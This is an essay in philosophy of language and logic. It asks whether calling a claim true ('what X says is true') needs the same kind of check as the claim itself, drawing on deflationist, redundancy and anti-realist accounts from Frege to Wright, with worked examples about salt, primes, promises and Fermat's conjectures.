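# Does "what X says is true" inherit the way the claim is verified, or is it plainly true?

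## What are we saying when we call a claim true?

A truth attribution is a statement that some claim is true, such as "it is true that salt dissolves in water" or "what Chen said is true". It is a second claim about a first, and like the first it can be correct or mistaken, well supported or a guess. Philosophers disagree about how much the second claim adds. The logician Gottlob Frege remarked in 1918 that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "it is true that I smell the scent of violets". Michael Dummett traced deflationism to this remark, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997). Deflationism is the view that truth has no underlying nature for philosophers to discover. Its opponents think that truth is a substantial property, such as correspondence to the facts, and that someone who calls a claim true is describing how it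 relates to the world.

People check arithmetic by proof, the contents of a jar by testing them, and a moral verdict by argument. When somebody calls such a claim true, does that statement need the same kind of check as the claim itself, and is it true in the same way? Or is it simply true, whatever the subject?

### Explicit, blind and general attributions

In an explicit attribution of truth, the speaker states the claim being called true, usually in the form "It is true that salt dissolves in water." A listener who has never heard the claim before learns exactly what it is. Without "it is true that", the rest is still a complete sentence. In the 1920s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey concluded that those words add nothing to the meaning, so someone who says "It is true that Caesar was murdered" is only saying that Caesar was murdered.

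A blind attribution refers to the claim without stating it, as in "what Chen said is true". Without "is true", only the noun phrase "what Chen said" is left, and it asserts nothing. The wording makes the attribution blind, even if the speaker knows what the claim is. A mathematician who says "Goldbach's conjecture is true" makes a blind attribution, although she knows the conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

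Speakers need blind attributions because they often want to endorse a claim that they cannot or would rather not repeat. The claim may be forty pages long, or they may have forgotten how it went. It may not exist yet, as in "The next thing that Bill says will be true", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006). Or it may be unknown, as in "The first sentence written by Plato is true", an example from the logician Alfred Tarski's *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944). Historians do not know which sentence Plato wrote first, so nobody can avoid the word "true" by writing out that sentence instead.

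A general attribution is about many claims at once, as in "everything Chen says is true". The need for this form comes from a gap in ordinary grammar. Suppose Jones trusts Smith completely. Jones will accept this:

If Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs.

Someone who accepts whatever Smith says, whether about planets, taxes or anything else, may want to express this in one sentence. A logician can write "for all p, if Smith says that p, then p", where p holds the place of a whole sentence. English has no everyday word that does this. The pronoun "it" stands in for a noun, so "whatever Smith says, it" is incomplete. Adding "is true" completes the sentence. The word "true" lets a speaker talk about claims as if they were objects while still committing to their content, whether it concerns planets or taxes. The alternative would be to list the claims, and for some general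 attributions of truth the list has no end. "Everything a Pope says is true" would become a conjunction of everything any pope has ever said or will say.

Logic depends on the general form. Tarski's example is "All consequences of true sentences are true". Anyone who reasons from premises relies on this principle, and nobody could state it by going through the sentences one at a time.

### Sentences and propositions

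When we call a claim true, we could be calling either the words true or what they express. A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" use different sentences to say the same thing, which philosophers call a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as the sharable objects of belief and similar attitudes, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. According to the Encyclopedia's *Structured Propositions* (1997), a sentence is true or false derivatively, because it expresses a true or false proposition.

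A sentence could have been false while the proposition it actually expresses remained true. If English speakers had used the word "salt" for sand, the sentence "salt dissolves in water" would have been false, but salt would still have dissolved in water. One sentence can also express several propositions. "This jar contains salt" expresses one proposition when the speaker points at the jar on the left and another when she points at the jar on the right, and perhaps only one of the two is true.

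In everyday talk, we call both sentences and propositions true. *Kripke on truth* (2011), a chapter on the work of the logician Saul Kripke, imagines a speaker who says "What X just said is true" and then has to tell a listener what X said. If the speaker quotes X's words, he seems to be calling a sentence true. If he reports that X said that snow is white, he seems to be calling a proposition true. Most of the time the choice makes no difference. Tarski applied "true" to sentences, largely for convenience, and accepted that truth then always belongs to a sentence of some particular language. Followers of the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine go further and deny that there are any propositions. In ordinary usage a claim is what somebody puts forward, whatever words they use, and in that sense a claim is a proposition.

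### The equivalence schema

Whatever else they disagree about, nearly all theories of truth make room for one pattern:

The proposition that p is true if and only if p.

This is the equivalence schema. It is a pattern for making statements, not a statement itself, because each "p" only marks a gap. Filling both gaps with the same declarative sentence produces an instance, such as "The proposition that salt dissolves in water is true if and only if salt dissolves in water." Here "if and only if" means that the proposition is true if salt dissolves in water and not true if it doesn't.

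The two sides of each instance have different subjects, even though the instances look empty. The left side applies the word "true" to a proposition, while the right side is about salt. The difference is clearer in Tarski's own version, which is about sentences. He wrote it as "X is true if, and only if, p", where a sentence replaces "p" and a name of that sentence replaces "X". The most convenient way to name a sentence is to put it in quotation marks, but Tarski also named "snow is white" by spelling it out, as a sentence of three words whose letters he listed by their places in the alphabet. Nobody would call it trivial that a sentence identified in that way is true if and only if snow is white.

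Tarski required any definition of truth to imply every instance of his schema. He also thought that the schema came close to what ordinary people mean by "true", and that questionnaires could test this. He had heard of one group in which only 15% accepted "agreeing with reality" as what they meant by "true", but 90% accepted the instance of the schema for a sentence like "it is snowing".

Philosophers disagree about how strong the "if and only if" is. Some think the two sides of an instance mean the same thing. Others, including the deflationist Paul Horwich, hold that the two sides could not differ in truth value, whether or not they mean the same thing. The weakest reading is that they do not in fact differ in truth value. Deflationists add that there is nothing more to say about truth than these instances, while their opponents accept the instances but want an explanation of why they hold.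 The schema for sentences also leads to a contradiction if it is applied without restriction to a sentence that denies its own truth, and theories of truth differ over how to prevent this.

### True, verified, warranted, certain

The equivalence schema has no clause about evidence. Tarski stressed that his conception of truth implies nothing about the conditions under which anyone may assert that snow is white, and he thought realists, idealists and empiricists could all accept it without giving up their positions.

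Truth is easy to confuse with verification, warrant and certainty. Someone has verified a claim when they have properly checked it and it has passed. They have warrant for a claim when their reasons are good enough to assert it. They are certain of it when they have no doubt left or, in a stricter sense, when their evidence leaves no room for doubt. All three describe people's relation to a claim.

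The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* uses a coin flip to separate truth from verification, evidence and certainty. Somebody flips a coin and never checks how it landed. If it landed heads, the claim "it landed heads" is true, even though nobody has verified it, has better than even odds to go on, or is entitled to feel certain. A claim can also be warranted but false. A cook who reads "salt" on a factory label has decent warrant for the claim that the packet contains salt, but the claim is false if the factory mislabeled the packet.

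Verificationists tie truth more closely to evidence, identifying it with being verifiable in principle. The coin poses little difficulty for them, since someone could have looked. Their view has more trouble with claims that no one could ever check, such as the claim that there is uranium in a region of the universe too distant for anyone to inspect before the universe ends. Most people would say that the uranium is either there or not, but verificationists have no reason to say so. Still, even on their view a claim can be true before anyone has verified it, which is enough for the coin example.

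### Three claims and how to check them

A verification method is the proper way to check a claim of a given kind. Epistemic status is broader and covers how people know or could know a claim, as well as how well supported it is. The oldest division in epistemic status is between what people can know a priori and what they can know only by observation. A person knows something a priori when the justification comes from reasoning or from understanding the claim rather than from observation, even if they needed experience to learn the words. A priori does not mean certain, since people can make mistakes in a long calculation. Knowledge by observation rests on what somebody has seen, heard, measured or recorded.

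**"7 is prime."** A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. If 7 were the product of two smaller whole numbers, one of them would be at most the square root of 7, which is about 2.6. That leaves only 2 to try, and dividing 7 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so 7 is prime. This check is a short proof, and it is a priori because it doesn't rely on observation.

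To check the claim **"This jar contains salt,"** somebody has to open the jar, because reasoning alone can't settle it. In a kitchen, a taste might be enough. A chemist who wanted to be surer that the white powder was table salt (sodium chloride) could hold a little in a flame, where sodium gives a strong yellow colour, then dissolve some more in water and add silver nitrate, which turns the solution cloudy white if chloride is present. Neither result is enough alone, since baking soda also colours a flame yellow and potassium chloride also clouds the solution. Together, they make a good case, though a carefully chosen mixture could still fool the chemist.

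**"Breaking that promise was wrong."** Suppose a man promised to drive his neighbour to a hospital appointment and went to a football match instead. Part of checking this claim is finding out, by observation or from witnesses, what he promised, whether the neighbour had released him from it, and what happened to the neighbour. But two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether he did wrong. The rest of the check is moral argument. They may appeal to a principle about when a promise binds, ask whether an afternoon's pleasure could excuse him, or compare the case with one in which he missed the appointment because he stopped to help at an accident. Philosophers dispute whether such argument yields knowledge and, if it does, what kind, including whether it is a priori. Some deny that moral claims are true or false at all.

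### Two questions about a truth attribution

We can call each of the three claims true by putting "it is true that" in front of it or, if Chen has made the claim, by saying "what Chen said is true". These attributions of truth raise two questions.

The epistemic question is how people check statements that a claim is true, and what epistemic status those statements have. One possible answer is that they inherit the method of verification from the claim, so "it is true that 7 is prime" needs a proof and "it is true that this jar contains salt" needs a test. The rival answer is that such a statement, being a claim about a claim, has its own method and status, which are the same whether the subject is numbers, jars or promises.

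The metaphysical question is what makes the attributions true. It becomes pressing for truth pluralists, who hold that claims can be true in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) motivates this position with the thought that correspondence seems a plausible account of truths about ladders and ladles, but a much less plausible one of truths about ethics or comedy. If the claim about the jar and the claim about the promise are true in different ways, an attribution of truth to either must be true in some way. One answer, which the philosopher Michael Lynch named the "inheritance view", is that the attribution is true in the same way as the claim it is about. The competing answer is that it is plainly true, which in Lynch's theory means true through truth itself rather than through a property specific to one subject.

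It seems a person could accept that we check "what X says is true" the same way we check X's claim, and still think that such statements are plainly true.

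## Is checking that a claim is true the same as checking the claim?

To check whether it is true that this jar contains salt, someone has to open the jar and test the contents. Once a chemist's tests confirm the claim, no further test is needed to show that it is true. Likewise, a person who has proved that 7 is prime has nothing left to do before agreeing that it is true. When the claim is stated explicitly, then, it seems almost too obvious to need an argument that checking the claim also checks that it is true. Philosophers have still argued for this on several grounds, which matter because some of them fail when the claim appears in quotation marks or is neither true nor false.

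### The case from Frege to Horwich

Frege wrote in 1892 that "5 is a prime number" and "The thought that 5 is a prime number is true" express the same thought. If so, there is only one thing to check. He could also explain why "true" seems to add something. People who assert a claim put it forward as true, and they do that just by saying a declarative sentence in earnest. "To do this we do not need the word 'true'," he wrote in an extract collected in *Some Frege Passages*. The word also can't make up for a lack of earnestness, so an actor who says "It is true that the theatre is on fire" in a play has not warned the audience.

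In his 1918 essay "Thoughts", Frege raised a difficulty for his own remark about violets. He asked whether it isn't a great result when a scientist, after long research, can finally say "My conjecture is true". It is a great result because of the research. Before the research, she had no right to assert her conjecture. Afterwards, she can both assert it and call it true because of the same experiments.

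Philosophers call Ramsey's version of the view the redundancy theory. In *Facts and Propositions*, Ramsey (1927) allowed that "it is true that" can add emphasis or show a statement's place in an argument, as in "It's true that he apologised, but he was late again." But he thought there was no separate problem of truth, and that the real problem was to explain what it is to judge something. For instance, we would need to explain how a person can judge that Caesar died in his bed when there is no such fact to judge.

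In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that "true" and "false" stand for nothing and only mark assertion and denial. He thought people who ask what truth is mostly want to know how to validate claims. On this view there couldn't be a general test for truth, because the method depends on the kind of claim. Mathematicians can validate their claims without observation, while empirical claims are hypotheses that people test against experience. Ayer also thought that moral judgments express feelings and are neither true nor false. Adding "it is true that" to "breaking that promise was wrong" would then add nothing to verify.

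In "Truth and Confirmation" (1949), Rudolf Carnap replied to colleagues who argued that scientists should stop using the word "true" because nobody can establish an empirical statement with complete certainty. He compared "The substance in this vessel is alcohol" with "The sentence 'The substance in this vessel is alcohol' is true." He regarded these as logically equivalent, so that nobody may accept one and reject the other. If uncertainty were a reason to stop calling the sentence true, it would be just as good a reason to stop saying that the vessel contains alcohol, and scientists would have to give up empirical science altogether. Whatever confirms the statement about the vessel confirms the statement about the sentence to the same degree.

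Carnap did not conclude that "true" means "confirmed". Chemists may confirm a sentence this afternoon that they had not confirmed this morning, but if the sentence specifies the time it is about, it makes no sense to say that it became true in between.

Paul Horwich's minimalism reaches the same conclusion without claiming that the two sentences have the same meaning. Horwich treats "true" as a genuine predicate of propositions. According to Dodd's *Deflationism trumps pluralism!*, Horwich's theory of truth consists only of the instances of the equivalence schema, minus those that lead to paradox. Horwich thinks that we accept these instances without deriving them from anything more basic, and that everything else we do with the word "true" follows from this acceptance. So although "the jar contains salt" and "it is true that the jar contains salt" are different claims, somebody who has tested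 the jar can infer the second from the first without further evidence.

Dodd is a deflationist too, but he doubts that even an infinite list of instances is enough. A person could accept every instance of "If Wittgenstein said p, then p is true" and still have no explanation of why she accepts "Everything Wittgenstein said is true", because a set of instances does not entail the generalisation. He prefers Wolfgang Künne's single principle that something is true just in case, for some way things may be said to be, it is the proposition that things are that way, and things are that way. Since every instance of the schema follows from this principle, choosing it over the list makes no difference to explicit attributions of truth.

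Incurvati and Schlöder defend a version of deflationism on which the meaning of "true" is given by rules that let us infer "p is true" from p and p from "p is true". The prosentential theory treats "that is true" as standing in for a sentence, much as "it" stands in for a noun. On both views, checking that a claim is true requires nothing beyond checking the claim.

On all these views, the claim that something is true inherits the original claim's epistemic status along with its method of verification. The equivalence between "7 is prime" and "it is true that 7 is prime" is a priori, so a proof that 7 is prime gives a priori knowledge of both. The corresponding equivalence for salt is also a priori, but it doesn't help anyone find out what is in the jar. At least on Horwich's view, checking a claim still differs slightly from checking that it is true. A child may work out that seven sweets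 won't divide into equal piles before she has any concept of truth. She has checked the claim but can't yet ask whether it is true, because she lacks a word or concept that no experiment would supply.

### The same point in probabilities

Most checks outside mathematics leave some doubt, so it helps to put the thesis in terms of probability. Let T be "it is true that p". The claim p and the attribution T could differ in two ways. Either p holds and T doesn't, or T holds and p doesn't. For someone who is certain of the equivalence, each of these possibilities has probability zero. Then

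P(p) = P(p and T) + P(p and not T) = P(p and T)

P(T) = P(p and T) + P(T and not p) = P(p and T)

and the two probabilities are equal. Evidence can't drive them apart later, because a possibility with probability zero stays at zero after any evidence that had some chance of turning up. If a flame test takes a chemist from 0.5 to 0.8 for "this jar contains salt", it takes her from 0.5 to 0.8 for "it is true that this jar contains salt".

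This depends on being certain of the equivalence, because surprising evidence can turn a small doubt about it into a large one. If someone gives the equivalence a probability of 0.99, her probabilities for p and T can differ by at most 0.01 at the start. But if she then receives evidence that had a probability of only 0.05, they can differ by as much as 0.01 divided by 0.05, which is 0.2.

Two claims can be equally probable on all evidence and still be checked in different ways. A perfect reasoner would give probability 1 to both "2 + 2 = 4" and Fermat's Last Theorem whatever the evidence, but nobody checks the theorem by adding 2 and 2. By contrast, anyone who understands both p and "it is true that p" can immediately infer the second from the first. The argument that "it is true that p" inherits the way p is verified depends on this immediacy as well as on the equal probabilities.

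### When the claim is in quotation marks

Carnap's example put the claim about alcohol in quotation marks, and this changes more than he allowed. Suppose a traveller finds a sentence written on a jar in a language she reads badly. She gives a probability of 0.9 to its meaning that the jar contains salt. From the look of the powder, she gives a probability of 0.8 to the jar's containing salt. If the sentence means something else, she has no idea what, and gives that unknown claim a probability of 0.5. Assuming that what the sentence means has no bearing on whether either claim holds, the probability that the sentence is true is

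0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77.

So the claim has a probability of 0.8 and "this sentence is true" has a probability of 0.77. If a dictionary removes all the traveller's doubt about the meaning, the probability that the sentence is true rises to 0.8, though she has learned nothing about the jar. If she instead tests the powder and becomes certain that it is salt, the probability rises only to 0.95, because the test gives her no information about what the words mean.

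The assumption of independence often fails in practice. If the person who labelled the jar was honest and knew what was in it, finding sand inside would be a reason to think that the words on the label didn't mean salt. Some philosophers use this kind of reasoning as a method of interpretation. In *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (Scruton and Wright 1976), Roger Scruton discusses Donald Davidson's proposal for interpreting an unknown language, in which the interpreter looks for correlations between the sentences that speakers accept as true and the conditions around them. This interpreter uses facts about the world to check what the sentences mean and, once she has some of the meanings, can use what people say to learn about the world.

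Rumfitt (2019), in *Truth*, reports that in a book drafted between 1927 and 1929 Frank Ramsey called a belief true if it is a belief that p, and p. Rumfitt adapts this definition to utterances, so that an utterance is true if and only if, for some P, the speaker says that P in producing it, and P. The traveller has to verify these two conditions differently, using a dictionary or an informant to check what the speaker said, and silver nitrate and a flame to check the claim about salt.

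This also affects whether a claim can be known a priori. "It is true that 7 is prime" can be known that way. But to know that the English sentence "7 is prime" is true, a person also has to know what "prime" means in English, which she learned by listening to people or reading a textbook. For a fluent speaker, doubt about the meaning is usually too small to notice. Carnap removed this doubt by defining a language by its rules, so that a sentence with a different meaning would belong to a different language. That is reasonable for the artificial languages he designed, but a traveller reading the label on a jar still has to find out which language it is in.

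The half about meaning can also fail because an utterance says nothing. If nobody says anything by uttering "Borogoves are mimsy", with Lewis Carroll's nonsense words, then on Ramsey's definition it is false that the utterance is true. An investigator could refute the attribution of truth by showing that the words are nonsense. Rumfitt prefers Peter Strawson's account, on which someone speaks truly if and only if things are as he says they are. A person who calls an utterance true in this sense presupposes, rather than asserts, that the speaker said something. If the speaker said nothing, the attribution has no content either, so there is nothing to verify or refute.

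### Claims that are neither true nor false

Michael Dummett thought that the equivalence fails for some meaningful claims, even without quotation marks. The usual example is "The king of France is wise", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell counted it as false, since on his analysis part of what the speaker asserts is that there is a king. Strawson held that the speaker only presupposes a king, and that the claim is neither true nor false without one. In his 1959 paper "Truth", Dummett pointed out that if a claim is neither true nor false, anyone who says that it is true is saying something false. The claim itself wouldn't be false, so "it is true that the king of France is wise" and "the king of France is wise" couldn't mean the same, contrary to the redundancy theory.

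Suppose that "Chen has stopped smoking" is true if Chen used to smoke and doesn't now, false if he still smokes, and neither if he never smoked. Someone gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If Dummett is right, "it is true that Chen has stopped smoking" is false in both the second and third cases, so its denial has a probability of 0.4, although the probability that Chen still smokes is only 0.3. Evidence that he never smoked would refute the claim that the sentence is true without showing that the sentence is false. But establishing that Chen used to smoke and has stopped would establish both the original claim and its truth.

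Russell replies that there are no such gaps, and the equivalence schema can be used to argue for his view. Suppose that neither p nor its negation is true. By the schema, if p is not true, then not p, and if not-p is not true, then not not-p. This gives us both not p and not not-p, which is a contradiction. The argument will persuade people who already accept the schema without exceptions, but Dummett meant his example to call that assumption into question.

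Other philosophers accept that some statements have no truth value, and hold that if "the king of France is wise" has none, neither does "it is true that the king of France is wise". Dummett anticipated this view and objected that the clause "that the king of France is wise" refers to a thought, which exists and isn't true, so calling it true ought to be false. But that follows only if every predicate is either true or false of every object. Rumfitt works in a logic without that assumption, in which a predicate may be undefined for some objects, and "true" could be undefined for thoughts that lack a truth value. English speakers seem to use the word both ways. "It isn't true that the king of France is wise, because there is no king" sounds normal, which fits Dummett's view, but the flat statement "That's false" sounds odd.

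One can also accept Dummett's point about meaning and keep the rules of inference that Incurvati and Schlöder start from, or Kripke's related rule that speakers may assert that a sentence is true just when they may assert the sentence itself. These rules can hold even if the corresponding "if and only if" statement fails for claims that are neither true nor false. So Dummett's objection is serious for Frege and Ramsey, who relied on sameness of meaning, but much less serious for the idea that verifying a claim is enough to verify that it is true.

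### Which side explains the other?

Explanation usually runs in only one direction, even between equivalent claims. At a given moment on a sunny day, a flagpole has a certain height if and only if it casts a shadow of a certain length. The height explains the shadow, but a surveyor may work out the height by measuring the shadow. So the order in which people learn two facts doesn't show which one explains the other.

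Aristotle similarly says in the *Categories* that there is a man if and only if the statement that there is a man is true, but that the man's existence is in some way the cause of the statement's being true, not the other way around. Most deflationists accept this, since they can put it as a remark about men and statements without any theory of truth. They care about the order in which we explain concepts. They start with claims that don't contain the word "true", such as claims about salt, and use the equivalence schema to introduce the word.

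Crispin Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, objects that we need not read the schema in that order and could start from the side with "true" on it. To understand the claim that the jar contains salt, a person must already see it as something a speaker can get right or wrong, whatever evidence the speaker has. If so, the person needs the concept of truth before anyone introduces the word, and the deflationist has assumed that concept in the part of the explanation that was supposed to be free of it. On both readings, the claim and the attribution pass the same checks, so the fact that they do doesn't settle which reading is right.

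### Why "not true" differs from "not warranted"

Wright tried to break the deadlock with an argument from negation. It starts from a premise close to inheritance of verification, that anyone who has warrant for p has warrant for thinking that p is true, and vice versa. So a speaker who aims to assert only what is true will assert the same things as one who aims to assert only what is warranted. A natural conclusion would be that truth is just warrant.

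Take the coin that somebody flipped and never looked at. The equivalence schema applies to "the coin did not land heads" as it does to any other claim:

"The coin did not land heads" is true if and only if the coin did not land heads.

It also applies to "the coin landed heads", and negating both sides of that instance gives:

"The coin landed heads" is not true if and only if the coin did not land heads.

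Putting these together:

"The coin did not land heads" is true if and only if "the coin landed heads" is not true.

If we replace "true" with "warranted", then "the coin did not land heads" is warranted if and only if "the coin landed heads" is not warranted. But nobody has looked, so neither claim is warranted, and the equivalence fails. Kölbel (1997) reconstructs the argument as concluding that truth and warranted assertibility coincide as norms but may not apply to all the same claims.

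Failing to verify p does not verify "it is not true that p". Mathematicians have looked for a proof of Goldbach's conjecture for centuries without success, but this doesn't show that the conjecture is not true. To show that, they would need a counterexample, which would also disprove the conjecture itself. So, leaving aside claims with no truth value, the way to check "it is not true that p" is to check the negation of p.

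Wright also took the argument to show that deflationism is unstable. He argued that the deflationist's own schema generates a standard that an unwarranted assertion can meet and a warranted one can miss. He thought that meeting this standard must consist in something, which would make truth a substantial property. Wright (1996), in *Response to Commentators*, reports Horwich's complaint that the argument depends on a non sequitur. Dodd also thinks it is unsound. Barton, in a thesis on Wright's system, criticizes the argument against deflationism but keeps the claim that warrant passes from a sentence to the statement that it is true.

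Many years later, in *Deflating inflationism?*, Wright (2022) conceded much of the point. He still holds that "true" cannot mean "assertible", but he accepts that a stubborn deflationist can explain the difference by the many rules that govern assertion. Speakers must hold back when the evidence is neutral, withdraw claims that new evidence undermines, and deny some claims outright. If speakers use the schema to introduce "true" into a practice with such rules, the word will behave differently from "assertible" under negation, even if true claims share no further status. Wright imagines a community without the word "true" whose members introduce an adjective purely to endorse claims they don't spell out. Anyone who asked them about the nature of the property it expresses would be misunderstanding the word.

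He finds this extreme form of deflationism "desperate and unmotivated" as a general account of our own concept of truth, though he knows of no proof that it is incoherent. The concession seems right, since the derivation uses only the schema and ordinary rules for negation, and the imaginary community could accept them all. Whether our own word is like theirs depends on what we use it for, and we can't settle that from the rules for negation alone.

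### Accounts that build verification into truth

The unseen coin example shows that truth is not the same as the warrant people happen to have now. Truth could still be connected with verification in subtler ways, and if it is, we would expect checking a claim to be the same as checking that it is true.

Mathematics provides the clearest case. In the type theory of the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, one defines a proposition by stating what counts as a proof of it, and one may judge A to be true once one has a proof of A. Anyone who has the short proof that 7 is prime may therefore judge that "7 is prime" is true. A proof of "A or B" has to be a proof of A or a proof of B, together with the information about which it is. A proof of "not A" is a method that would turn any proof of A into a contradiction. Lacking a proof of A is therefore not enough to prove "not A", so Martin-Löf avoids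 the mistake about the coin. He also distinguishes the truth of a proposition, which requires that it can be proved, from knowledge that it is true, which requires having a proof.

This is much harder to do for jars of salt, because further tests might overturn a chemist's verdict, whereas a proof settles a theorem for good. Wright also notes, in *A Plurality of Pluralisms*, that outside mathematics, what counts as evidence for a statement depends on many of our other beliefs, so nobody can write down the conditions for asserting each statement just from the meanings of its parts.

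Dummett nevertheless argued for extending the approach beyond mathematics. As Scruton presents him in his half of the paper with Wright, Dummett starts from the thought that a speaker must be able to show in practice that she understands a sentence. A realist holds that a sentence may be true because of conditions that no one could verify. Dummett asks how anyone could show that she grasps such conditions. Scruton's example is "There will always be a city here," which no finite amount of watching could establish. Dummett's own is "Jones was brave," said of a dead man who never faced danger. The realist thinks that Jones must have been either brave or not. The anti-realist sees no reason to say so if nothing Jones did, and nothing anyone could find out about him, counts either way.

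Examples like Jones expose anti-realists to a version of the argument from negation. Suppose that every truth has evidence available for it. If no evidence is available that Jones was brave, it isn't true that he was. So it is true that he was not brave, and evidence must be available for that. A lack of evidence that he was brave therefore guarantees evidence that he wasn't. Wright replies that the anti-realist can accept the conditional "if there is no evidence for p, there is evidence for not-p" without accepting that there is always evidence one way or the other. That conclusion also requires the assumption that evidence for p either is available or isn't, which is an instance of the law of excluded middle. Anti-realists of Dummett's kind, like intuitionist mathematicians, already decline to accept that law in general. Their position is therefore consistent, but it requires revising classical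 logic, which many philosophers are unwilling to do.

Another question is which evidence counts. Charles Sanders Peirce is usually read as identifying the true claims with those that investigators would agree on if they could carry inquiry to an ideal limit. Wright thinks the hypothetical "would" causes a problem. The claim that conditions for inquiry will never be ideal is very probably true. On Peirce's definition, it is true if and only if people inquiring under ideal conditions would believe it. But people in those conditions could see that it was false. Hilary Putnam required only conditions good enough for the particular claim, such as being in the study with the lights on if the claim is that there is a chair in the study. Wright thinks the problem can still arise, because bringing about those conditions might change the facts in question.

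His alternative is superassertibility. A claim is superassertible if someone could reach a state of information that warrants it, and it would stay warranted however much more information came in and however closely anyone examined its grounds. This definition doesn't rely on an ideal limit. Superassertibility differs from present warrant because later evidence will undermine some of what we now have good reason to believe.

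If truth were superassertibility, calling a claim true would amount to a prediction about all future evidence. Wright argues that checking this prediction doesn't add much to checking the claim, because a claim doesn't lose its warrant merely through the passage of time. A chemist with warrant for "this jar contains salt" may expect the next sound investigation to agree with her. Once it did, she could expect the same of the one after it, and so on through any series of improvements. Wright admits that the argument needs closer examination, and its weak point may be the length of the series. If each new body of evidence has a 0.95 chance of leaving the claim warranted, given that it was warranted before, the chance that it stays warranted through fourteen of them is a little under a half. Someone could have excellent reasons for a scientific theory today and still suspect that it will eventually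 be overturned.

Superassertibility also has to satisfy the equivalence schema, and Wright shows that it does in any subject where every truth can be known. If p is true, somebody could know it, and he takes whatever can be known on the basis of reasons to be superassertible. Conversely, if p were superassertible but false, not-p would be true, and therefore knowable and superassertible too, but two contradictory claims can't both be superassertible. Wright thinks comedy meets the condition that every truth can be known, because it is hard to make sense of a joke being funny in a way nobody could ever appreciate, and he is inclined to say the same about morals. The condition is not met where a claim may be true without any possible evidence for it. If realists are right that there may be uranium in places nobody could ever get evidence about, the truth of the claim that it is there can't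 consist in the claim's being superassertible.

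## What if you do not know what was said?

Chen writes a claim on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope. A colleague who watched him write it says, "What Chen wrote is true." Someone who has seen only the envelope can't test this the way she would test "it is true that this jar contains salt", because she doesn't know whether the claim is about salt, prime numbers or promises. She may still have good evidence about whether the colleague is right.

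### The part about the speaker

Ramsey's definition of a true belief, as a belief that p, where p, carries over to blind attributions. "What Chen said is true" becomes:

For some p, Chen said that p, and p.

This is too weak. If Chen said ten things this morning and nine were false, the tenth would be enough to make the formula hold. "What Chen said" suggests a single claim, so the analysis also needs a uniqueness clause:

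For some p, (1) Chen said that p, (2) for every q, if Chen said that q, then the claim that q is the same as the claim that p, and (3) p.

Grover, Camp and Belnap (1975) gave "Goldbach's conjecture is true" this form in *A Prosentential Theory of Truth*. They saw that clause (2) has to compare claims, not wordings, since more than one sentence can express the same conjecture, but they left open what makes the conjecture the same. For example, Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742 that every whole number greater than 2 is the sum of three primes, counting 1 as a prime. Mathematicians now state his conjecture in terms of even numbers and two primes. Anyone applying clause (2) has to decide whether that is the same conjecture in different words.

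The attribution can go wrong because Chen said nothing, because he said several things, or because what he said is false. Only the last depends on facts about salt or numbers. If he said nothing, the attribution is false on Russell's account and has no truth value on Strawson's. Slater (2004), in *Ramseying Liars*, compares "what Nixon states", used when Nixon has said nothing, to a phrase about a fiction, with nothing to settle what it refers to. If Chen said several things, listeners may take the speaker to mean all of them. Frápolli, in *Did Ramsey Ever Endorse a Redundancy Theory of Truth?*, says that "What Victoria says is true" can endorse one of Victoria's remarks or everything she says.

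Some logicians doubt that "for some p" makes sense, since variables in standard logic take the place of names, and "and p" needs a sentence. Christensen (2011), in *Propositional Quantification*, argues that the standard quantifier works with some adjustments. Künne (2008), in *The Modest, or Quantificational, Account of Truth*, whose own principle has the same form, answers the doubt by arguing that ordinary English already has what "and p" needs, because "things are that way" can stand in for a whole sentence.

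Peter Geach worried that the two occurrences of p might not mean the same. His example was a horse that won the Derby under the name Running Rein and turned out to be Maccabeus, who was too old to run. Lord George Bentinck discovered that Running Rein was four years old, but he did not discover that Maccabeus was four, which racing people already knew. Geach concluded that a name after "discovered that" does more than name a horse. If so, finding out what Bentinck believed might not tell us which claim about the horse to check. Rumfitt (2014) replies in *Truth and Meaning* that the name can have a richer meaning in both places, as long as that meaning also determines which horse it names. Bentinck was right because the horse was as he believed it to be, and the same sentence can report his belief and describe the horse.

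### What Fermat conjectured

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no cube is the sum of two cubes, and likewise for all higher powers (leaving zero aside). Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. "What Fermat conjectured is true" is still less secure than the theorem, because Wiles's proof can't establish what Fermat wrote. Fermat's copy of the book is lost, and historians know about the note because his son printed it in 1670. Their evidence for clause (1) is therefore historical, and a forged note would undermine it without affecting the theorem.

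Fermat also conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime, but Euler found that the next one, 4,294,967,297, is 641 times 6,700,417. So "what Fermat conjectured" fails the uniqueness clause unless the context limits it to the note in the margin. If Fermat had written this conjecture there instead, "what Fermat conjectured in that margin is true" would have been false, with no change in arithmetic. The attribution is therefore contingent, even though the theorem could not have been false. Nobody can know the attribution a priori either, because reasoning alone cannot establish what Fermat wrote.

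Rumfitt notices a related difference in content. The belief that Caesar was murdered is about Caesar, but on Ramsey's definition, to call that belief true is to say that things are as it represents them, without mentioning Caesar or murder.

"What Fermat conjectured" can also be just a way of mentioning one particular claim, the one about cubes and higher powers. Similarly, "the number of planets could have been odd" is true if "the number of planets" means however many planets there are, since there could have been seven, but false if the phrase is just a way of mentioning the number eight, which could not have been odd. To tell how a speaker is using "what Fermat conjectured", we could ask her what she would say if the note turned out to be a forgery. A historian assessing Fermat's judgement would withdraw her statement, but a number theorist who used the phrase to save words would say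 that she was talking about the theorem, whoever thought of it.

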